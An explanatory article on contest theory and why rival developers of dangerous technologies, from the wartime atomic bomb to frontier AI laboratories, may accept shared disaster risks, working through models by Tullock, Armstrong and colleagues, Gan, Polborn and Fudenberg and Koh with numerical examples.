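# How exclusive prizes and shared global risks shape race incentives

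## What are a contest, an exclusive prize and a shared risk?

Some races give the winner nearly the whole reward but expose every competitor to the same disaster. Economists study them with contest theory, a branch of game theory that grew out of work on lobbying and patents and now covers wars, elections, lawsuits and the development of new technology. The central claim is that each competitor may take more risk than they would all choose together. Whether this holds depends on how much the losers get, how strongly effort affects who wins, and whose carelessness can cause the disaster.

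The wartime race for the atomic bomb is an example of a contest with an exclusive prize and a shared risk. In 1942 the United States and Germany each had a nuclear project, and whoever finished a working weapon first could expect a decisive advantage in the war. Leading physicists on both sides also worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the winners. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) opens with this episode. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, at first thought it better to lose to the Nazis than to accept any chance of ending mankind. He later decided that he would stop if the calculated chance was above roughly three in a million. It was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn doubts that anyone could have bounded the chance so precisely, because the main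 uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right model.

The military advantage was an exclusive prize, a reward that goes entirely or almost entirely to the winner. The danger of setting the atmosphere on fire was a shared risk, a chance of disaster that harms every competitor, and possibly outsiders, no matter who causes it.

A contest is a rivalry in which each competitor's effort or risk-taking raises its own chance of a prize and lowers the others' chances. A tournament is a contest that pays by rank, so a sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same medal as one who wins by a full second. To predict what competitors will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. They compare it with the joint optimum, the set of choices that gives the competitors the highest total payoff. The joint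 optimum leaves out customers' gains and bystanders' losses, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, so it is not the best outcome for society.

### From effort to a chance of winning

A contest success function is the formula that turns the competitors' efforts into their chances of winning. Two are standard. The economist Gordon Tullock made the ratio form popular in his work on lobbying:

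p_i = x_i^a / (x_1^a + x_2^a + … + x_n^a)

Here x_i is competitor i's effort and p_i is its chance of winning. The exponent a is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. When a is 0, everyone has the same chance regardless of effort. When a is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. As a grows without limit, the chance of winning for the competitor with the most effort approaches 1, even if its lead is slight.

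| Decisiveness (a) | Chance of winning with 10% more effort than a single rival | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

The logit form depends only on differences in effort:

p_i = e^(k·x_i) / (e^(k·x_1) + e^(k·x_2) + … + e^(k·x_n))

The number k now measures decisiveness. With k at 0.04, a lead of 10 units over a single rival gives a 60% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 110 and 100 or 10 and 0. In the ratio form with a at 1, the same two leads give 52% and 100%. (Terminology varies: some economists count both formulas as members of a wider logit family.)

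In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) showed that the choice of formula can decide whether a race starts at all. Suppose two rivals spend nothing and have even chances. Under the ratio form, the smallest outlay raises the spender's chance from 50% to 100%, so peace can never be an equilibrium. Under the logit form, with a prize of 100 and k at 0.04, the first unit of effort adds 1 to expected winnings and costs 1, so neither rival gains by starting. Hirshleifer also considered a case in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and keeps a 7% chance.

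Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the logit form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical foundations of contest functions into four types and report that each can yield the ratio form. Both forms appear in models of dangerous races. Polborn uses the ratio form, while Gan applies a logit form to the dates at which AI laboratories reach a milestone.

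### What the rivals spend

In the basic Tullock contest, n equal competitors spend money on a prize worth V, decisiveness is 1, and nobody gets the money back. Competitor i therefore expects

V × x_i / (total spending) − x_i

One more unit of spending raises i's expected winnings by V times the rivals' spending, divided by the square of total spending. Competitor i keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. When all n competitors spend the same amount x, the rivals' spending is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Solving for x gives

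x = (n − 1)V / n²

As more competitors enter a contest, each spends less, but their total spending uses up more of the prize's value. For a prize worth 100, two competitors spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and each expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Ten competitors spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects a net gain of only 10 − 9 = 1.

The spending is a waste for the group, because equal competitors have equal chances whether each spends 25 or 1. One competitor can raise its chance of winning only by lowering a rival's, which economists call business stealing. The group would do best if everyone spent next to nothing, but this does not hold without an enforceable agreement. If two rivals agree to spend 1 each, each expects 49. A rival who breaks the agreement and spends 9 has a 90% chance of winning and expects 81. The waste grows with decisiveness, and at a = 2, two competitors spend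 50 each, which between them equals the whole prize.

This conclusion assumes that the effort has no use of its own. Nitzan and a co-author distinguish on this basis between lobbying contests, where society wants as little effort as possible, and contests whose designer may want as much as possible because they benefit from it.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyzed a case in which the effort is useful. Two workers compete, and each one's output is the sum of effort and luck. The worker with the higher output receives W1, the other receives W2, and the margin does not matter. In the equilibrium,

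marginal cost of effort = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

where g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave two equally hard-working rivals almost level. Effort rises with the gap between the prizes. The level of the prizes affects only whether the workers enter. Suppose that effort m costs m²/2, so that its marginal cost is m, and that g(0) is 0.05. Prizes of 60 and 40 then produce an effort of 1, and prizes of 100 and 0 produce an effort of 5, although the total purse is the same. Less luck means a higher g(0), so that a little extra effort is more likely to change the result. It plays a part close to that of decisiveness.

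Lazear and Rosen found that competing employers would choose a pay gap that brings out the efficient amount of work. They used this result to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, since the top salary motivates everyone who still hopes to earn it. In a later paper on elimination tournaments, Rosen noted that most professional tournaments also concentrate their prize money heavily on the top ranks. A large gap can make competitors accept more danger as well as work harder, and then stronger incentives are not clearly a benefit.

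### Patent races

A patent race is a contest over time. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms that each pay a sum at the start and have a random discovery date. A larger payment raises a firm's discovery rate, which is its chance of success per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. If the race runs until someone succeeds, a firm's chance of winning is its own discovery rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, which is the ratio form again.

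Suppose one firm has a discovery rate of 0.2 a year and its rival a rate of 0.1. The faster firm has a two-in-three chance of winning. The average wait for the first discovery is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, against 5 years if the faster firm worked alone. The rivalry therefore produces an earlier discovery, which has value, whereas the basic Tullock contest produces nothing of value. Loury nevertheless found that the firms spend more than the joint optimum, because each ignores the loss it causes its rivals by moving faster, and that too many firms enter the race.

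How firms respond to more rivals depends on how they pay. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, compare Loury's model, in which each firm spends less when more rivals enter, with a version that Lee and Wilde published in 1980. In the Lee and Wilde version, a firm pays a running cost until somebody succeeds, and each firm spends more when more rivals enter. A new rival lowers a firm's expected reward in both models. With running costs, it also shortens the race and so lowers the firm's expected cost, and on balance the firm speeds up.

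### Private risk, shared risk and three routes to disaster

None of these models includes a disaster. Competitors can lose their stakes, as Loury's firms lose the sum they paid at the start, but that is a private risk, a chance of loss that falls only on the competitor who takes it. A laggard, the competitor behind in a race, may take such a risk even when success is unlikely, because it has no better way to win the prize.

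A self-interested competitor counts all the expected harm from a private risk, but only its own part of the expected harm from a shared one. For example, a gamble with a 1-in-100 chance of losing 500 has an expected loss of 5 if the risk is private. If the gambler and four rivals would each lose 500, the group's expected loss is 25, but the gambler still counts only 5. The remaining 20 is the risk externality, the part of the expected harm from one competitor's choice that falls on others.

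The risk of a shared disaster also depends on how the competitors' separate choices combine. In some races, only the winner's choice affects the risk. This is the natural assumption when one project succeeds and the others stop, as in the 2016 model of competing AI teams by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. A loser's recklessness then does no direct harm, because nobody switches its machine on.

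In other races the most reckless competitor sets the danger for all. Economists call this a weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied the rule for goods that a whole community enjoys, such as protection from disaster. He found that people fall less far short of the ideal amount under this rule than when contributions add up, because anyone who slacks ruins the result for themselves too. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that for identical people the best weakest-link equilibrium is the joint optimum. In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding is lowest under this rule, consistent with the theory.

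These encouraging results come from settings without a prize for the least careful competitor. Polborn adds such a prize to a model in which competitors choose how powerful to make a technology, and disaster strikes if anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, only the highest choice affects the danger. A competitor more careful than the most reckless one therefore lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it has an incentive to loosen its own restrictions.

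The danger can also grow with every competitor's choice, as it does when each one could cause an accident on its own. In Gan's model, for example, every laboratory's research adds to a common hazard that would destroy what they all have at stake. One laboratory's caution then always reduces the danger somewhat, though its rivals receive most of the benefit.

A numerical example shows how the three rules differ. Three rivals take risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, and their chances of winning are 20%, 30% and 50%, respectively. For simplicity, the chances of winning stay fixed when a rival becomes more careful, and the accidents in the last row are independent.

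| What sets the danger | Chance of disaster | If the most careful rival cuts its risk from 1% to 0 | If the most reckless rival cuts its risk from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's choice only | 5.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| The most reckless competitor's choice | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Every competitor's choice | 12.7% | 11.8% | 4.9% |

It is not always obvious which rule fits a real race. If the first atomic bomb had ended both the war and the rival project, only the winner's precautions would have counted. If both sides had gone on to test weapons, the most reckless test would have mattered, because any risk of igniting the atmosphere would have been present wherever a bomb was tested. The risks of ordinary accidents at separate plants would have added up. Results about the number of competitors, the severity of the disaster and the value of one competitor's restraint all depend on which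 of the three rules holds.

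## Why would a rational competitor accept a disaster risk that it also bears?

A competitor that would lose everything in a disaster can still lack enough reason to be careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gives the best-known argument for this. The report is about teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but the same mathematics applies to any technology where haste helps a team finish first and endangers everyone if that team wins.

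In the model, each of n competing teams has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The disaster could be extinction, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a smaller accident would also fit if it led to a complete ban on the technology, because every firm would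 then lose the same thing.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and m. Going from no safety to full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so m measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins when m is 10, but it almost entirely determines the winner when m is 0.1.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI organizations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it, so they are in effect ignorant of their own capability. (They found more danger when teams do know capabilities.)

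### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose each of the n teams has chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team now considers cutting its safety level by a small amount d.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by d/m. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s·e. The expected gain is d·s·e/m.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and it now faces an extra chance d of ruining its own victory. The expected cost is d/n.

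The team keeps cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = m/(en) if m is below en, and s = 1 otherwise

At safety level s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Competitors do not cut safety all the way to zero, because the gain from a cut shrinks as s falls, and winning is worth little if the technology will probably fail.

If two teams with e = 1 and m = 1 both have a safety of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 from the higher chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the higher risk of disaster, so each wants to cut. At a safety of 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither gains by cutting further. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team wins half the time, and half of those wins are safe, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both were fully safe, each would still win half the time, and its expected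 payoff would be 0.5.

Full safety is therefore the joint optimum, but it does not last without an agreement. The table shows what one team can expect if it cuts safety while its rival stays fully safe.

| The team's safety | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff | Its rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 0.536 | 0.405 |
| 0.82 | 66.4% | 0.544 | 0.336 |
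| 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.438 | 0.125 |

The team gains most by cutting its precautions to about 0.82. Cutting straight to 0.5 would backfire, because the team would usually win but half its wins would end in disaster. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is about 0.62, and so on down towards 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet of this kind, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

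One team also cannot fix the situation alone. If it returned to full safety while its rival stayed at 0.5, it would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the rival would usually win. The team therefore accepts a risk that it also bears, because refusing it would mainly make the less safe rival more likely to win.

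A dangerous race is not inevitable. When m is 2, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by half as much, and the same two teams choose full safety. As m approaches zero, they take almost no precautions.

### Underweighting is not a mistake about the odds

These teams underweight the disaster in the sense that they take more risk than is jointly optimal, not that they misjudge the odds. Both teams in the example know that the chance of disaster is 50%, and each has made its best choice given what the other is doing, so further study of the risk would not change their choices.

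*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds excessive risk-taking even among firms that are patient and risk-neutral, and that know each other to be rational. Real competitors may also be overconfident, which is a separate problem. Better information can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to take excessive risks.

A competitor can have good reason to join a race even if it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies real options theory, which puts a value on being able to wait before investing. It identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible although the projected net value is negative. Racing can still be rational there if losing to a rival would be worse.

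### Business stealing and the risk externality

A team that cuts safety takes some of its rivals' chance of winning (business stealing) and, if it wins, exposes them to a greater chance of disaster (the risk externality).

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the rivals' combined loss from business stealing is d·s·e/m, exactly what the team gains. The risk externality is

d(n − 1)(1 − e)/n

because the team wins with probability 1/n, and a disaster then costs each of the other n − 1 teams the 1 − e that they would have received from its safe victory.

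At e = 1 the risk externality is zero, because the losers get nothing even from a rival's safe victory and a disaster leaves them no worse off. Business stealing accounts for the whole fall in each team's expected payoff, from 0.5 to 0.25. The common comparison between dangerous races and pollution doesn't explain this case, because the problem with pollution is that the polluter ignores harm to others.

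When e = 0, a disaster harms the losers as much as the winner, so the risk externality is at its largest. The teams still choose full safety, because no team gains by winning instead of a rival. In this model, the risk externality never starts a race, but it makes things worse once the teams have a reason to compete.

Between these extremes, business stealing and the externality both matter, and they reinforce each other. Take two teams with e = 0.5 and m = 0.5. Safety is again 0.5 and the chance of disaster 50%. If each team also counted its rival's expected loss from a disaster, the expected loss from a small cut in safety would rise from 0.5d to 0.75d. With the gain from winning unchanged, safety would rise to 0.75 and the chance of disaster would fall to 25%. If the teams instead stopped caring who won, safety would rise to 1 and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. Removing business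 stealing therefore lowers the risk by 50 percentage points if it is removed first, but by only 25 if the externality has already been removed.

### A decomposition for AI laboratories

Gan separates the same two causes in a working paper dated November 2026. Laboratories in the model choose their speed but not their level of precaution. Each devotes a constant share of its compute (its chips, data centers and electricity) to making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

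More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates every month and reduces the danger. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, though it also spends longer at each level. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory also owns a business that it keeps whether it wins or loses, unless a disaster destroys them all. The prize is worth three times as much as one such business, so the winner ends up with 4 units and each loser with 1, which Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity of 0.75. Because a disaster would destroy the losers' businesses too, the risk externality applies.

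Gan measures danger by hazard, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of disaster of about 11%.

How much must cumulative hazard fall to justify another month of delay? Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it by the effect of the whole industry taking one month longer. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

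N·r + k(N − 1)p

A common rule, which sets one pace for every laboratory, requires a reduction of only r. The symbols have the following meanings and values.

- N is the number of laboratories, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a payoff loses in value by arriving a month later. It is 0.25%.
- k is the decisiveness of the contest, which is 0.075. One month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.
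- p is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake, which is 0.5. It is not a chance of winning.

The racing hurdle is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under the common rule it is 0.25%, about 1/33 as much.

The formula is easier to follow from the position of one laboratory considering whether to slow down alone. Suppose that a month's delay by all three laboratories would cut cumulative hazard by 8.25%. This laboratory's research produces a third of the hazard, so its delay alone cuts the total by only 2.75%. The laboratory loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting, and its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. With a prize of 3 units, that lower chance means a loss of 0.05 units, or 2.5% of its expected payoff of 2 units. The two losses add up to 2.75%, so the laboratory just breaks even.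 If all three delayed together, hazard would fall by the full 8.25%, their chances of winning would not change, and each would lose only the 0.25% from discounting.

Gan then removes the contest, so the prize no longer depends on speed. In a separate case, Gan removes the risk externality, so each laboratory accounts for all the hazard its research creates for the industry.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of disaster |
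|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both causes present | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Risk externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The probability of disaster is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest eliminates 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap, if it is done before removing the externality, but only the remaining 27 points, or 39%, if it is done afterward. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard from its research acts as if every private benefit of speed, including the benefit of winning the contest, were three times as large.

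These probabilities illustrate how the incentives combine and are not forecasts. Several inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The example assumes three companies, a 1.5-year race and a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, with the figures given "for the sake of example".

Gan also did not measure the strength of the contest in a real market. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of k that would make them do so. The 7.5% in the hurdle is therefore the amount needed to match that assumption. Still, if laboratories would race that hard despite so much danger, discounting and the risk externality alone could not explain it, because together they supply a hurdle of only 0.75% in Gan's model.

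The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of disaster at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the risk externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, discounting and the externality would push laboratories past the assumed pace even without a contest. Both causes are present throughout, but the numbers do not establish which one matters more in practice.

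### What the argument takes for granted

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that their practical conclusions depend on the results holding up in more realistic models. The results depend heavily on the assumptions that taking safety precautions slows competitors down, that the prize is fixed, and that the competitors choose simultaneously.

The argument applies only to precautions that reduce a competitor's chance of winning. If a precaution also speeds up the work, for instance by catching faults before they cause long delays, a self-interested team will adopt it without any agreement. The argument also requires that slowing down make the technology safer. In Gan's model it does, because safety knowledge grows during the delay. Without that growth, extra months would only prolong the exposure to a dangerous system, and even a common rule would not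 slow the laboratories down.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1 however much safety the winner chose, and Gan's prize is also fixed. If buyers paid more for a technology with a good safety record, a team that cut corners would win a smaller prize and have less incentive to cut them. Gan also leaves out what laboratories earn from customers during the race. Fudenberg and Koh replace the single final prize with profits that two firms earn continuously. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the firms still have an incentive to go too far.

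The assumption of simultaneous choice is harder to defend for a race that lasts years. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their safety level once, without seeing what the others do, and Gan's laboratories keep the same research share throughout. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a model with one simultaneous choice cannot be used to study whether competitors could watch each other and slow down together. In their own model, each firm advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its rival sees the stop at once, and the danger ends when both have stopped.

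Suppose two such firms divide a constant flow of profit by the logit formula, with k at 0.1. The hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each unit of technology. Advancing adds nothing to their total profit, so together they would do best never to start. But when the firms are tied, one more unit raises a firm's profit by 5% if its rival stands still. Advancing is worth the danger until the hazard also reaches 5%, at level 5. Neither firm goes further, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that in every equilibrium of this example, the firms stop between about level 4 and level 5, with a chance of disaster between 8% and 12%.

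Watching each other therefore limits the race, but the firms still go further than is best for them jointly. When a firm learns only very slowly that its rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause development and restart it. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible development, and the firms are in danger only when their technology is ahead of it. Two firms with equally advanced technology both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety knowledge, but race if they are far ahead. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience all favor pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge allows. Under some conditions on how heavily firms discount the future, though, permanent racing is the only equilibrium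 outcome, even when their technology does not start ahead of safety knowledge.

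## How much does it matter that the winner takes everything?

In a winner-take-all race, winning is worth much more than losing, and a small lead may be enough to win. These two features have separate effects. If decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead determines the winner, is high enough, competitors take large risks even for a small prize. But if going first brings little gain and rivals can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, competitors may wait instead of rushing.

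### Matching the most reckless competitor

In Polborn's model, each of N players develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses its level of looseness, x. This could be the explosive yield of an atomic bomb or how much an AI system may do on its own. A higher x makes the technology more powerful and carries no direct penalty. Disaster strikes if the highest x reaches an unknown threshold. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize under the ratio form, with decisiveness a.

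A disaster gives every player −1, a survivor who loses gets 0, and the winner gets p. (Here p is the value of the prize, not a probability.) Each player therefore expects

(chance of no disaster) × (chance of winning) × p − (chance of disaster)

If p is 0.5, a player would break even on a gamble with a two-in-three chance of the prize and a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the disaster is death, the prize must be very valuable for the player to break even at those odds.

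Suppose that two players have chosen 3 and 5, and that a is 4. If there is no disaster, the tighter player has only an 11% chance of winning. It can raise this to 50% by moving to 5, without adding to the danger, and it will do so if it values the prize at all. In every equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same x. Polborn notes that if loosening is expensive, players who care much less about winning may stay tighter.

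Polborn applies the same reasoning to criminal gangs. More violence helps a gang dominate a city, but too much brings a government crackdown on all the gangs.

Nobody gains by being more careful than everyone else, so maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. There may also be safer equilibria, at any x where no player wants to be less careful than the rest. The benefit of being less careful is proportional to p, while the extra chance of disaster is the same whoever causes it. The player that values the prize most therefore has the strongest reason to be less careful. If that player has no reason to leave x, neither does anyone else, so the safest equilibrium depends only on that player's p.

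The model does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's view that the best one is a natural meeting point, and adds that only the best one remains if the players choose one after another. The reckless equilibrium is also less durable when competitors can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and can see each other pause, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, but racing is no longer one when the hazard is high.

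### How loose is the safest equilibrium?

Suppose that all N players have chosen the same x, and one considers loosening its own by 1%.

- If there is no disaster, its chance of winning rises by about a(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The expected gain is this increase multiplied by p and by the chance of no disaster.
- The chance of a disaster also rises. A disaster would cost the player 1, plus the p/N that it could otherwise expect from the contest.

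The size of that second effect depends on the survival elasticity of x, which is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding disaster when x rises by 1%. For example, if loosening from 100 to 101 lowers that chance from 60% to 58.8%, a 2% fall, the elasticity is 2. The player has no reason to loosen further if

[(N − 1)/N²] × [p/(1 + p/N)] × a ≤ survival elasticity of x

(When p is below 1, the left side shrinks as N grows, so two players are the most dangerous number in this model.)

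For example, suppose there are two players, with p = 0.5 and a = 4. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the loosest available setting is x = 9. Any x up to 1 is safe, while x = 9 carries an 89% chance of disaster. The left side of the condition is ¼ × 0.4 × 4 = 0.4. Between 1 and 9, the survival elasticity is x/(10 − x), which reaches 0.4 when x is about 2.86.

| Looseness chosen by both players | Chance of disaster | One player's gain from loosening by 1% | Its cost |
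|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.0044 | 0.0028 |
| 2.86 | 21% | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.0033 | 0.0056 |

The safest equilibrium is therefore x = 2.86, with a disaster probability of about 21%, even though each player values the prize at only half the disaster loss. Every higher x up to 9 is also an equilibrium. At x = 4, for instance, neither player would loosen further or tighten alone.

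If both had stayed at 1, each would have expected a payoff of 0.25. At 2.86, each expects about −0.01, slightly worse than losing a race with no risk of disaster. Quitting would not help, because the rival's choice would keep the danger at 21%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race to artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

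In Polborn's model, a lone developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway and a looser technology (a higher x) would only add danger. This result depends on the assumption that looser technology is useful only for beating rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits can grow with its technology even when its rival makes no progress, so a firm without an active rival may also accept some danger.

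Lowering a from 4 to 1, with the prize and threshold unchanged, isolates the effect of decisiveness. At x = 1, loosening by 1% now produces a gain of 0.00125 and a loss of 0.00139, so neither player goes beyond 1, and the safest equilibrium carries no risk. The winner still takes the whole prize, but using a slightly looser technology no longer improves a player's odds of winning enough to justify the danger.

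### Large risks for small prizes

The next table extends the illustration to other levels of decisiveness and to a prize worth one-twentieth of the disaster loss. It shows the probability of disaster in the safest equilibrium.

| Decisiveness (a) | Prize worth 0.5 | Prize worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 0% |
| 10 | 44% | 1% |
| 40 | 78% | 25% |
| 100 | 89% | 50% |

Rational players can reach the 50% risk in the bottom right figure, even though each risks a loss of 1 for a prize of 0.05, because neither ever chooses that risk as a whole. Suppose both are at 1. When a is 100, being 1% looser than a single rival raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which adds about 0.0115 to expected winnings. It raises the chance of disaster by only 0.11 percentage points, which adds about 0.0011 to the expected loss. The rival then has a strong incentive to match, which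 returns the chance of winning to 50% but leaves the extra danger in place. Both players have the same incentive to loosen further at every level up to about 5.5.

For small prizes, the danger depends almost entirely on p multiplied by a. For example, the risk is 25% when the prize p is 0.05 and a is 40, and 21% when p is 0.5 and a is 4. An agreement to share the winnings would lower p, but a more decisive contest, which raises a, could cancel the effect.

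Polborn's numerical example has no completely safe region, and the players value the prize at a tenth of the disaster loss. With two players, the formula gives a disaster probability of about 7% when *a* is 3 and 42% when *a* is 30. Polborn also proves that for any positive prize, the loosest setting is the only equilibrium once decisiveness is high enough.

That level can be unrealistically high. Taken at face value, Arthur Compton's limit of three chances in a million implies a prize worth only about 0.000003 of the disaster loss. Two players with that valuation would take no risk in the illustration unless a exceeded roughly 150,000. At that level, a lead of a thousandth of one percent would give an 82% chance of winning, and real contests involve too much luck for such a small lead to matter that much. The argument is much more worrying when competitors value the prize at a tenth or a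 twentieth of the disaster loss, either because they want to win very badly or because the disaster is less than extinction.

Polborn's contest formula can also describe each player's share of the benefits instead of its chance of winning them all. The incentives are identical for players who care only about expected value, because a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 60% of it. In this model, the incentives therefore depend on how much a slightly looser player can take from its rivals, not on whether one winner takes everything.

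Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also find, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest the same for firms that watch each other over time. In the earlier example of two firms dividing a constant flow of profit, with k at 0.1, the firms stopped by level 5 with at most a 12% chance of disaster. If k is 0.2, they may go as far as level 10, where the chance is 39%.

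The lower limit moves much less, from about level 4 to level 5. If one firm stops early, the other soon has most of the profit and gains little by going further. Higher decisiveness therefore raises the worst possible outcome and widens the range of outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh find that the lower limit falls again when contests are even more decisive.

### When going second is better

In Polborn's model, players can't learn from each other's failures because the first failure ends the game for everyone. Failures of many new technologies do less damage, so a firm that waits can see what happened to the pioneer.

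Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms with new AI products that may be unsafe in *AI Safety and Competition*. Each firm either launches at once or spends the first period testing and then decides whether to launch. Launching reveals for certain whether the product is safe, while testing may miss a danger. A firm that launches an unsafe product pays liability and can withdraw the product before it does further harm. If one firm launches a safe product and the other enters later, the pioneer keeps a market share of k, between half and all of the market. This share measures how exclusive the prize is. A pioneer may keep a large share because its users supply data that improve the product, or because customers find it costly to switch.

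Suppose that a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods and an unsafe one costs 140. If both firms launch at the same time, they split the profit or the cost equally. The two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. Tests always show correctly whether a product is safe.

An immediate launch loses 20 on average in the first period, and testing would reveal the same information for free. The firms' combined expected profit is highest if both wait, which gives each 25. If both launch immediately, each expects 15. If only one does, the payoffs depend on the pioneer's later share.

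| Pioneer's later share | Expected profit from launching alone | Expected profit from waiting while the rival launches | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.5 | 22.5 | Both wait |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | Both wait or both launch |
| 95% | 27.5 | 2.5 | Both launch |

When the pioneer's share is 95%, each firm gains by launching early whatever the other does, so both do and end up with 15 instead of 25. At 80%, each firm will launch early if it expects its rival to, and wait otherwise. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to the fear of missing out. In the illustration, this kind of race becomes possible when the pioneer's share passes 70%, and above 90% an early launch is the only equilibrium.

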